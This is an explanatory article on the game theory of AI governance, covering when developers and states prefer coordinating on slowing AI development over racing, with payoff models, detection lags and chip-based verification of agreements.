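# When Do Actors Have More Reason to Coordinate on AI Governance Than to Defect?

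## What counts as pressure to defect and pressure to coordinate

AI governance is the rules, agreements and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Part of it works only if several parties accept the same limit, such as a cap on the size of training runs or a waiting period before a release. Companies and states that would all gain from such a limit may each gain more by breaking it or staying out. Economists, political scientists and computer scientists have studied when this happens and what changes it, often with methods from research on arms control and pollution.

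Suppose two frontier developers (companies that build the most capable general AI models of their time), Alder and Birch, each have a new model nearly ready. They agree to hold both models back for six months while safety researchers run tests. In the second month, Alder's managers begin to wonder whether Birch has really stopped. If Birch is still training in private, Alder will come out of the pause half a year behind. Birch's managers have the same worry about Alder. Doubt on both sides is enough to make the agreement fail, even if neither company is reckless.

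This example resembles a real situation. Within nine hours on 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. This approach, called pacing, means slowing the growth of AI capability, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe the same obstacle as in the example. Each firm may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead, and hidden capabilities make restraint even harder.

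Defection pressure on Alder is what it would gain by breaking the limit while Birch keeps to it, plus what it fears losing if it alone holds back. Coordination pressure is what it would lose by defecting (the safety that both companies share, Birch's future cooperation, and access to markets or supplies), plus any penalties it would face. Which pressure is stronger depends on the actor configuration, meaning who the parties are, how many there are, how unequal they are, and which rules, suppliers and buyers constrain them.

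### Cheating and free-riding

Defection takes two forms, cheating and free-riding. Birch cheats if it signs the agreement and then trains in secret. A third company, Cedar, free-rides if it declines to sign and sells its own model while Alder and Birch wait. Cedar then benefits from whatever the safety researchers learn during the pause without delaying its own model. Economists study free-riding through public-goods games, which *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) summarises as games where individuals share in a common return while contributing too little to it.

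A rule that deters cheating can make free-riding worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that Cedar values signing and complying at 3, signing and cheating at 5, and staying outside at 4, because refusing to sign loses it some goodwill. Without inspections, Cedar signs and cheats. If the members then add inspections and a fine that together cut the value of cheating to 2, Cedar does best by staying out, because the fine applies only to members. Inspections may also widen the gap between staying out and complying. They make Alder and Birch more likely to wait, which leaves Cedar with less competition, and they may expose members' trade secrets to inspectors, which makes membership less attractive.

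Inspections can also lead a company to join if it had stayed out for fear of being the only honest member. For Cedar to join, the members would have to make staying out less attractive as well. If outsiders lost access to advanced chips or government contracts, and this reduced the value of staying out from 4 to 2, Cedar would sign and comply. An agreement is self-enforcing if each member prefers to keep it and none prefers to leave, without any higher authority over them.

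### The four payoffs

Game theorists describe the position of Alder and Birch with four payoffs. T, for temptation, is what a company gets if it defects alone. R, for reward, is what each gets if both hold back. P, for punishment, is what each gets if both defect. S, for sucker's payoff, is what a company gets if it holds back alone.

In a prisoner's dilemma the order is T > R > P > S. Alder does better by defecting whatever Birch does, since T exceeds R if Birch restrains itself and P exceeds S if Birch defects. The same is true for Birch, so both companies defect and end with P, although both would prefer R. A trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt or assurance game, has the order R > T > P > S. Alder still does better by defecting if Birch defects, but restraint is now its best choice if Birch restrains itself. The game has two stable outcomes, joint restraint and joint defection, and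 which one occurs depends on what each company expects the other to do.

So the comparison of T with R separates the two games. Three researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, worked out what that comparison depends on. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, consider two countries that each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one of them reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, meaning AI that can substitute for human thought on most or all tasks of economic or military value. The winner receives A and the other country receives B. A country that keeps to the baseline pace against an accelerating rival wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both bear a cost c, which stands for misuse, loss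 of control or war between great powers. In the four letters, their payoffs are:

- R = 0.5A + 0.5B
- T = (1 − x)A + xB − c
- P = 0.5A + 0.5B − c
- S = xA + (1 − x)B − c

T − R equals (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a trust dilemma when it is smaller. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, accelerating alone brings an expected advantage of 2. With c at 1, the payoffs are T = 7, R = 6, P = 5 and S = 3, which is a prisoner's dilemma. With c at 3, they are R = 6, T = 5, P = 3 and S = 1, which is a trust dilemma.

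Fear of catastrophe has a limited effect in this model. If a rival accelerates, both countries bear the shared cost c whatever the other does, so P exceeds S by (0.5 − x)(A − B) regardless of c. A higher c removes the temptation to race against a restrained rival, but it never makes restraint the better response to a rival that is already racing.

That result depends on how the model treats risk and on both sides having the same payoffs. In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a leading state and a lagging one. If a catastrophe would be severe enough, a state in their model prefers to pause even if its rival keeps racing. Under some settings, the leader pauses while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. Describing that case takes a separate set of the four letters for each state,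 because their payoffs differ.

Writers disagree about which game an AI race resembles, largely because they disagree about how bad a race would be for its winner. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the race is a trust dilemma, because a system powerful enough to defeat every rival military would also be powerful enough to ruin the state that built it, through war, loss of control or the collapse of domestic checks on power. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with a prisoner's dilemma, which advocates of racing seem to assume, and move towards a trust dilemma in steps. They lower P, the payoff when both sides race, because a joint race raises the risk of catastrophe. They then lower T, the payoff for racing alone, from 4 to 3 because the winner may not gain lasting dominance. T then equals R, the payoff for mutual restraint, so racing is no better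 than restraint if the rival holds back. They warn that only the order of their numbers matters.

In a deadlock, with T > P > R > S, both sides prefer a joint race to joint restraint, so they gain nothing from an agreement to hold back. The single-round payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) have this order, but risk builds up over the whole race. Two players who always choose the safe option expect 59 points each, while two who never do expect 68 points each multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Joint safety is therefore worth more once the risk of disaster passes about 13 per cent, though each player still has a reason to choose the unsafe option in every round.

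| Game | Order | Published example (T, R, P, S) | What joint restraint needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | 4, 3, 2, 0 (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum) | Changed payoffs, or repeated play |
| Trust dilemma | R > T > P > S | 2, 10, 1, 0 (*The Manhattan Trap*) | Confidence that the other side will hold back |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | 2.4, 1, 2, 0.6 (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*) | A higher value on restraint, or a higher cost of racing |

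The right remedy depends on which dilemma the players face. *The Manhattan Trap* distinguishes commitment, which changes a player's payoffs, from verification, which lets one party check whether another is keeping to an agreement. In a trust dilemma, verification can be enough, because each side wants to hold back once it can see the other doing so. In a prisoner's dilemma that is played only once, Alder could watch Birch's data centres continuously and would still gain by defecting, because verification doesn't change the payoffs.

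### What repetition changes

Developers seldom meet only once. They release models every few months, and each can answer this round's conduct in the next. Suppose Alder and Birch both follow a rule that game theorists call grim trigger: hold back as long as the other does, and after a single defection race for ever. Let d be the weight that Alder puts on the next round relative to the present one. Permanent restraint is then worth R + dR + d²R and so on, which sums to R/(1 − d). Defecting now brings T once and P in every later round, a total of T + dP/(1 − d). Restraint is at least as good when

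d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At a weight of 0.6, restraint is worth 7.5 and defection 6.5. At a weight of 0.4, restraint is worth 5 and defection about 5.7, so Alder defects.

Here the size of the payoffs matters as well as their order, so the balance between defection and coordination pressure can shift even when the type of game stays the same. When Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower P from 2 to 1 and leave T at 4 and R at 3, the game remains a prisoner's dilemma, but the threshold falls from one half to one third. This is because the threat of a joint race is more effective when the race would be worse.

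The weight d combines patience with the chance that there will be a next round. If Alder values next year's profit at 0.9 of this year's and sees a 90 per cent chance that the contest continues, d is 0.81. If it comes to think the next model has an even chance of settling the contest, d drops to 0.45 and restraint fails, even though T, R, P and S are unchanged. Abraham and colleagues regard this as the main difference between AGI and the standard repeated game, since the arrival of AGI ends play. In their repeated version, cooperation becomes easier as the chance of AGI in any one round falls, provided the countries earn more in the meantime from joint restraint than from a joint race.

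The formula also requires that the players not both know which round is the last. If they do, they will defect in it, which leaves them nothing to protect in the round before, so they will defect there too, and so on back to the first round. Each must also see the other's defection before the next round, which a long detection lag would prevent. Even with a weight above the threshold, restraint is possible but not certain, because racing in every round is also stable. Repetition therefore turns a prisoner's dilemma into something close to a trust dilemma, in which Alder still has to believe that Birch will hold back.

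### Chips, government purchasing and treaty rules

Alder and Birch belong to only one layer of actors. States regulate them and compete with each other, suppliers provide their chips and data centres, and buyers, including governments, pay for the results. Actors from different layers already meet. *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026) reports that officials in Washington discussed a voluntary safety accord with its signatories in December 2026, and that the companies present included the developers OpenAI and Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia. Three levers work through these layers.

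**Chips.** Developers train and run AI models with compute, the processing power that comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. A chokepoint is a stage of chip supply controlled by so few firms or states that they can deny others access to it. Whoever controls a chokepoint can lower T by refusing chips to a defector. States have so far used this power mostly against rivals. Abraham and colleagues note that successive American administrations have restricted exports and investment both to promote innovation at home and to keep critical inputs from competitors.

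**Government purchasing.** A government that buys AI services can require its suppliers to accept outside testing or a limit on training. A supplier that defects then loses the contract, which lowers T by the contract's value to that supplier. This has little effect on a developer that sells nothing to that government.

**Treaty rules.** States can write a treaty that includes inspections and penalties to deter cheating, and trade restrictions against non-members to deter free-riding. They can also delay all obligations until enough states have joined, so that nobody receives S by moving first. If membership then passes a tipping threshold, a certain number or share of members, every state still outside is better off joining.

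### Why pressure has to be inferred

No one can measure Alder's T or R directly, because the payoffs that govern its choice are its managers' expectations, which may be wrong. Roussel and colleagues make the same point about states, which act on how bad they think a catastrophe would be, whether or not they are right. An actor's beliefs can also change in response to what its rivals do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state that races may persuade its opponent that racing is necessary. Asking the managers helps only a little, since a company that wants regulation, or wants to avoid it, has reason to exaggerate the pressure it is under.

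Conduct alone also doesn't show which pressures an actor faces. Alder and Birch would race in a prisoner's dilemma, in a deadlock, and in a trust dilemma where neither trusted the other. An observer who sees them race cannot tell which of these is the cause, although the remedies differ. Restraint can also have more than one cause. According to *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026), Anthropic put off the main training run of its next flagship model by at least six weeks in late 2026 and gave stronger safeguards as the reason. At another company, a chip shortage could produce an equally long delay.

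An observer can watch how actors respond when their setting changes and compare them with similar actors whose setting stayed the same. Suppose a government announces that it will buy AI services only from developers that admit outside testers. Over the next year, its suppliers take six weeks longer to release each product. Developers that sell nothing to the government take four weeks longer, because a security incident has alarmed the whole industry. The purchasing rule then accounts for about two of the suppliers' six extra weeks, or less if the suppliers were more cautious to begin with.

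The available evidence meets this standard to different degrees. Formal models show which payoffs make restraint stable, but researchers choose those payoffs, so a model cannot establish that any real company faces them. Experimenters can change one feature of a setting and watch how people or AI models respond, but the stakes are far smaller than a company's survival or a state's security. Statistical studies of treaties follow many governments over many years and can compare members with non-members. Their weakness is selection effects, where an agreement gets credit for behaviour its members would have shown anyway. Case histories recover motives, bargaining and the order of events, but there are few of them, and a limit on warheads or ship fuel differs in many ways from a limit on training runs. The conduct of AI companies and governments is more direct evidence, but the record is short,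 much of it comes from the companies' own announcements, and several possible causes have usually changed in the same month.

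## Theoretical models of AI races: risk, lead and number of competitors

Formal models of AI races derive the payoffs T, R, P and S from more basic quantities, such as the risk of catastrophe, the size of a lead and the number of racers. These models all stem from *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 article by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In its model, teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides once how much speed to give up for safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates a team's capability as how quickly it could finish with no precautions. Enmity is how much a team minds a rival's victory compared with a disaster.

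A two-team example with invented numbers shows why the lead matters. Alder's capability exceeds Birch's by Δ. Each team's speed is its capability minus its safety level, and the winner's safety level is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If Alder chooses safety level s, Birch can match its speed by choosing s − Δ. Winning at that level is worth s − Δ to Birch, while letting Alder win is worth (1 − e)s. Birch will therefore try to win if s is above Δ/e, so Alder limits its safety level to Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, Alder's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. Increasing the lead to 0.5 lowers that chance to 50 per cent. Halving enmity instead, with the lead still at 0.2, lowers it to 60 per cent.

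Each team chooses only once, so the model cannot show whether rivals would slow down if they could observe and respond to each other. Later models allow for this interaction.

### When two companies both gain by slowing down

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a full race). A company's capability is the sum of its past speeds. Safety represents the state of alignment research (work on making AI systems act as their developers intend) and the readiness of institutions, and it advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits can strike only while the more capable company is above the safety level. The hazard, meaning the rate at which disaster strikes if it has not struck yet, stays level or rises as capability moves further ahead of safety. During a pause, models that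 are already too capable stay dangerous until safety catches up.

Each company's profit is exp(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. The number α measures how fast a company's own progress raises its profit, and β how fast its rival's progress lowers it. Since α is larger than β, both companies earn more when they advance together. Development costs nothing in the model, and the companies care about a disaster only because it ends their profits.

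Suppose Alder and Birch start level with each other and with safety, each earning 1 a year, and that the hazard above the safety level is a constant λ. With a discount rate of r, they can compare two plans:

- **Joint pacing.** Both move at speed g. Profits grow at g(α − β) a year without risk, which is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)).
- **Joint racing.** Both move at speed 1. Profits grow at α − β a year until disaster strikes, which is worth 1/(r + λ − (α − β)).

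Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β), where λ is the risk that the companies avoid by slowing down and the right-hand side is the profit growth they give up. If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.04, racing raises profits by 4 per cent a year and pacing by 2 per cent, so pacing is better once the hazard passes 2 per cent a year. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, pacing is worth 12.5. Racing is worth 14.3 at a hazard of 1 per cent, 12.5 at 2 per cent and 11.1 at 3 per cent.

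If the hazard grows with distance from safety, it has no single value for this comparison. Fudenberg and Koh therefore use an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety level worth the same as it is under the growing hazard. A more patient company gives more weight to the later, more dangerous years of a race, so its effective hazard is higher.

A plan that is better for both companies may still fail if one of them expects the other to race. Fudenberg and Koh look for pairs of strategies that depend only on the current positions and that neither company wants to abandon. They find three regions, illustrated here with α = 0.10 and β = 0.06:

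| Effective hazard | In the example | What is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 2% a year | Only racing |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | 2% to 5% a year | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 5% a year | Only pacing |

In the lowest region, a company that races earns at least the joint-racing payoff whatever its rival does, and that payoff is higher than the one from joint pacing. The upper cutoff applies to a company leading a rival that never slows down. If the leader slows to the pace of safety, it gives up 5 per cent of annual profit growth and gains only a period without risk, so the hazard must exceed 5 per cent to make slowing worthwhile. If both slow down, each gives up only 2 per cent, because its rival's progress also does less damage. A company level with its rival gains no safety by slowing alone, since the rival then moves ahead and exposes both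 to the risk.

The middle region is a trust dilemma. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader is exactly at the safety level and its rival has half the leader's capability. If the rival will slow down once it catches up, the leader's restraint brings permanent safety. If the rival will race regardless, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of initial profit by waiting for it and 0.3448 by racing at once, so the leader races even though the gain is only about 1.5 per cent.

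Faster progress in safety, a higher hazard and greater patience all favour pacing. But safety research alone cannot rule out racing. When the hazard rises in proportion to distance from safety, and the rise is slow enough, racing stays stable even if safety advances almost as fast as the companies can. Cooperation can also be unsafe, because for some values in the middle region the two companies can both earn more by taking turns to develop beyond the safety level than by pacing.

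### Hidden capability and distrust

Companies often finish a model well before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a deployment lag, L, during which a new model earns nothing, endangers nobody and stays hidden from the rival. If Alder exceeds the agreed pace, Birch won't find out for L years. By the time Birch responds, Alder has a lasting lead of (1 − g)L.

Pacing cannot be sustained at any lag when the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, can be sustained up to a maximum lag when it is between the cutoffs, and can be sustained at any lag once it reaches the upper cutoff. With the values above, the paper's formula gives a maximum lag of about five months at a constant hazard of 2.1 per cent a year, 2.2 years at 2.5 per cent and 4.8 years at 3 per cent. Joint racing is stable at every lag. Companies could shorten the lag by letting an embedded evaluator such as METR,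 which tests frontier models, follow their internal progress.

The assumption that unreleased models endanger nobody is doubtful. Fudenberg and Koh themselves cite METR's May 2026 assessment of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. If hidden models can cause a disaster, secretly breaking the pace becomes less attractive because it brings danger sooner, but each month of secrecy also becomes more harmful to everyone else.

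*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that cannot resume development once they stop. The danger comes from building new capability, so a company that stops can keep selling what it has without further risk. If each company immediately sees when the other stops, neither develops capability beyond a certain level. A company left racing alone would prefer to stop at that level, so either company can stop first, knowing the other will follow. If companies learn of a stop too slowly, racing until disaster also becomes a stable outcome.

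They then add the possibility that the rival is a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels, immediate stopping and a race to disaster are both stable. When trust is high, two rational companies are unlikely to race forever. At intermediate trust, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because each company would rather stop second and loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only when detection is faster still.

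Roussel and colleagues note that in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, knowing too much about a rival's progress raises the risk. Each team in that model learns how close its rival is before making its only choice. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, companies learn about conduct while they can still respond to it. An evaluator who confirmed that Birch was keeping to the agreed pace would help sustain the agreement, while a leak showing that Birch was almost level with Alder could lead Alder to cut its precautions.

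Two executives have described their position in terms that fit a trust dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* recounts that in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These remarks are weak evidence of what the two men prefer, because an executive who preferred to race anyway would lose little by making them.

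### States and the value of coming first

States may value military or political advantage more than profit. In the simplest model of their choice, from RAND, they weigh the advantage of moving first against a downside of acceleration that they all share. The repeated version by Abraham and colleagues also includes interim returns, which are what countries earn from ordinary AI progress in each round before AGI arrives.

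In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, accelerating alone is worth 7 and joint restraint is worth 6 when AGI arrives. Suppose that in each round without AGI, a country earns 2 under joint restraint, 3 if it accelerates alone, 1.5 in a joint race and 1 if it holds back alone. If each country must fix its strategy at the start, restraint fails, because a lone accelerator does better both before and when AGI arrives. If both follow the grim trigger rule, whether restraint lasts depends on the chance of AGI in each round. At a 10 per cent chance, lasting restraint is worth 24 and defection about 20. At a 50 per cent chance, restraint is worth 8 and defection 8.25, so the agreement breaks down.

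This result holds only if joint restraint leaves countries better off than a joint race before AGI arrives, which Abraham and colleagues do not estimate. They list assumptions that could change the outcome. If a second racer added to the shared losses, each country would have less reason to accelerate in response to the other. A country that could cheaply copy the winner would also have less to fear from coming second. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic about the contest between the United States and China. It argues that fear of a rival's decisive advantage leads players to minimise the "alignment tax", the time and computing power that safety work takes. It cites AI companies that have closed safety teams as evidence, although a company could do so for other reasons.

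Roussel and colleagues separate several quantities that the RAND model combines. Their two states differ by a capability gap and face a winner's advantage, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (winner takes all). They are unsure how much capability superintelligence would require, or whether anyone can build it. Each state either pauses, which the model treats as fully safe, or races, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The cost of a catastrophe, C, is measured against a safe win worth 1, and it can be greater than 1. The stable outcomes form four "worlds":

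- **Safe Harmony.** Catastrophe looks so costly that both states pause.
- **Preemption.** Both race, because each fears the other's first-mover advantage more than it fears catastrophe.
- **Trust.** The two states face a trust dilemma.
- **Subversion.** The leader pauses, and the laggard races to overtake it.

The first three correspond roughly to Fudenberg and Koh's regions for equal companies. The smaller the winner's advantage, the less harmful a catastrophe has to be for a joint pause to be stable. Some doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence also helps, because neither state can be confident that a sprint would succeed.

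In a simplified calculation, the case for pausing depends heavily on the 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The calculation assumes that the winner takes everything, and that a state would certainly win if it raced and certainly lose to a careful rival if it paused. If a safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −C, pausing is worth 0 and racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15C. Pausing is then better only if a catastrophe is more than about 5.7 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the risk were 5 per cent, a catastrophe would have to be more than 19 times as bad.

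Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers. In one dataset of more than 2,700 respondents, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extremely bad outcomes. These answers do not show how much of that risk comes from racing. Two of the preprint's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad agreement that it is safe. This does not affect the algebra, but it is a reason to check the choice of inputs. Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium currently appears limited, but argue that it is growing as fear of losing control spreads. They cite open letters and opinion polls, which measure the views of researchers and the public more directly than those of governments.

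### Leaders and laggards

In the 2016 model, a large lead makes the race safer because the leader can take precautions without losing first place. Roussel and colleagues likewise find that racing is most likely when competitors are nearly even, because skipping a few precautions can then decide who wins. But in their Subversion world, a lead makes the two states' interests diverge, since a pause by the leader gives the laggard its best chance to catch up. Persuading only the leader of the danger could therefore let the less cautious state win.

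Fudenberg and Koh's September model treats parity more favourably. In its pacing equilibrium, a company that is behind always races until it draws level, and the two companies pace together only after that. The leader can wait for its rival, continue for a while and then wait, or race for ever. It races for ever when safety is too far behind, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and the danger would continue throughout the pause. The follower has a reason to hurry, because waiting becomes less attractive to the leader the longer the follower takes to catch up.

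The disagreement about parity comes mostly from timing. Teams that choose only once cannot respond to each other, so a small cut in safety can win the prize when they are nearly level. Companies that observe each other can respond when a rival suddenly speeds up, which makes parity easier to maintain. A close race is therefore more dangerous when progress is hidden, or when a single advance would decide the race before anyone could react. The RAND model offers little evidence on this point because its two countries are identical.

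### More competitors

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which each company divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk that AGI ends in disaster. When the industry's resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of disaster rises.

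They also find that above a critical number of companies, the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for the company that succeeds, yet companies still race. Suppose AGI is worth 10 to the winner if there is no disaster, a disaster costs every company 20, and the chance of disaster is 40 per cent whoever wins. The winner then expects 6 minus 8, or −2. A company that stays out while a rival builds AGI expects −8, so it would rather compete. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the authors work, points out that this can explain why executives warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while investing heavily.

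The effect of limits on chips also depends on the critical number. More resources for each company always bring AGI closer, but they lower the risk of disaster on one side of that number and raise it on the other. With few companies, extra resources can make the outcome safer, because developers can do more safety work while also developing AI faster. Cutting computing power could then reduce safety as well as speed. The paper suggests that consolidation and a cautious public AI project could be beneficial in some circumstances.

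*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives illustrative numbers for the effect of competition. In its model, three developers choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. If they race, they take 18 months to go from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4 per cent. If they kept racing but each had to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, the chance would fall only to about 54 per cent.

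The racing pace differs from the common rule because each developer bears only part of the danger its speed creates and can win a larger share of the market by arriving early. In the main case, Gan attributes most of the gap to the contest for the market, but this finding depends heavily on how he builds the model. He assumes that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, then sets the strength of the contest at whatever level produces that choice. The contest therefore accounts for everything the other forces leave unexplained.

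Gan also finds that each developer races harder as the number of developers grows, provided the industry's total hazard at a given research effort stays the same. If each additional developer adds its own hazard instead, individual developers may slow down, but total risk still rises in his calculations. If developers published all capability research in full and immediately, nobody could get ahead, so there would be no race. In practice, companies publish late and keep some results private.

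Restraint does not always require fewer companies, though. Fudenberg and Koh note in *Racing to Ruin* that their argument for stopping at a common limit extends to any number of companies. Each can stop knowing that the others will see it has stopped, until the last one also prefers to stop. This requires every company to be rational and visible to all the others, which becomes less plausible as the number of companies grows.

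The models disagree more about what one company can achieve alone. According to UChicago Harris's summary, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down if one company credibly commits to caution. Gan finds that rivals slow down only partly, so one developer's restraint achieves much less than a rule binding all of them. In his model, rivals' responses also depend on how the prize is structured.

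### Whether a large lead can buy time for safety

Some arguments for racing hold that a large lead lets a company be careful, so a responsible company could build a lead quickly and use it for safety work later. Suppose a company is two years ahead of its rival when its models become dangerous. It can stop for 20 months of testing and still finish first, whereas a two-month lead would leave it almost no time to test. The wider case for racing treats AGI development as an arms race. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum both quote Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 writing as a leading statement of that case, and both dispute it.

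The argument is stronger if safety research needs powerful models, either to study or to do some of the research. A month of safety work near the dangerous level would then be worth more than a month years earlier. Gan's main scenario also favours late caution, because he assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in the last three of the 18 months.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing uses up the time that a lead is supposed to provide. If development runs twice as fast, each generation of models is current for half as long, which leaves half the time to learn from it. Suppose Alder would reach the dangerous level in four years at a normal pace. If it raced, it would get there in two years with a one-year lead. If it then paused for that whole year, it would have three years for safety work instead of four. Racing would allow more safety work overall only if research during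 the pause were more than twice as productive as before, and nobody has established whether it would be. Some of the necessary work would also gain little from better models, since legislatures and rival governments need time to reach agreements.

Leads may also be hard to win and keep. Competitors can learn from a leader's published models, and well-resourced states can probably steal unpublished ones. On a five-level scale of cybersecurity, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place AI companies at level two or three, while only level five would withstand a determined state. A rival that feared permanent defeat might also sabotage data centres. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, could still create a wide gap, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own systems.

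Even a secure lead may not lead an actor to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader far beyond the safety level keeps racing. The 2016 model and that of Roussel and colleagues take the size of the lead as given, so their results on its benefits leave out the downsides of competing for it. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's table, even in the version where T equals R, racing is never the worse choice, and it is the better one against a rival that races. Their case for restraint therefore depends on the claim that holding back makes a rival less likely to race, which the table does not represent.

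### Quantities that nobody has measured

Researchers have had to assume the values on which these models depend most:

| Quantity | Value used | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of safety progress, relative to the fastest possible development | 0.5 and 0.9 in examples (Fudenberg and Koh) | Illustration |
| Risk of catastrophe if a state races | 15% (Roussel and colleagues) | Surveys of researchers on related questions |
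| Risk of catastrophe at full speed | 75%, with 25% as a lower case (Gan) | A published scenario for the higher figure |
| Chance that a cautious country still comes first | Anything below 50% (Abraham and colleagues) | Assumption |

A catastrophe of this kind has never happened, so there is no past frequency for estimating its likelihood. Safety and capability also have no common unit for comparing how fast they advance. Enmity, the winner's advantage and the critical number of companies are equally uncertain. Gan's results depend on the values he assumes. If the period he studies were shorter than about 13 months, or the risk at full speed were below about 12 per cent, no strength of competition could produce the racing speed he assumes.

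Company records could also show how long finished models stay hidden before release, and how much revenue a company gains when it moves ahead or loses when a rival does. Better revenue figures could change the conclusions a great deal. In the worked example, joint racing raised profits by 4 per cent a year, and a hazard of 2 per cent was enough to favour pacing. If joint racing raised profits by 40 per cent a year, the hazard would have to reach 20 per cent to favour pacing. The model would then also need a discount rate above 40 per cent, because profits growing at that rate forever would otherwise have infinite value.

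## Theoretical models of agreements: detection, penalties and membership

The terms of an agreement determine how soon members notice cheating, what a cheater loses, and what a company gives up by staying outside. All three affect the payoffs T, R, P and S, so changing one clause can make an agreement hold or fail even if the race itself stays the same.

### How quickly members discover cheating

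In the repeated game, Alder held back if the weight d that it put on the next round was at least (T − R)/(T − P). That assumed Birch would see a defection after one round. Suppose instead that Birch needs L rounds to find out. Compared with permanent restraint, Alder gains T − R in each of those L rounds and loses R − P in every later one. Adding up both streams, with each round weighted by d, restraint is at least as good when

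d^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the earlier payoffs of T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the weight Alder must place on future payoffs rises from 0.50 to 0.79 if Birch takes three rounds to detect a defection, and to 0.89 if it takes six. If Alder's weight is 0.81, the agreement holds with a lag of three rounds but not four.

The formula optimistically assumes that Alder falls straight back to P after discovery. A company that has trained in secret may instead keep its lead, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of hidden capability. If that lead made each later round worth 2 to Alder rather than 1, the weight it needs at a lag of three rounds would rise from 0.79 to 0.87.

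The chance of discovery also depends on the size of the violation. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose fitting AI chips with a tamper-resistant "guarantee processor" that can prove to outsiders how the chip has behaved, or block work that breaks a rule. Among other checks, inspectors would test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If a state had tampered with 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one, but with 100 devices the chance would be below 10 per cent. A secret training run needs many chips, but stealing a powerful model may take only one compromised device, which this sampling would almost always miss.

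### A model of agreements enforced through chips

Aarne and Petrie use four quantities to work out when two states would keep to such an agreement:

- U(C) is the value of continued cooperation, which they set at 1.
- U(W) is the value of winning a race without a catastrophe.
- P(doom) is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe for both sides.
- P(W | D) is the chance that the first state to defect wins the race.

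Once a state discovers a defection, it abandons the agreement too. Losing the race and a catastrophe are both worth 0. Defecting first is therefore worth U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D), and the agreement is stable if this is less than 1.

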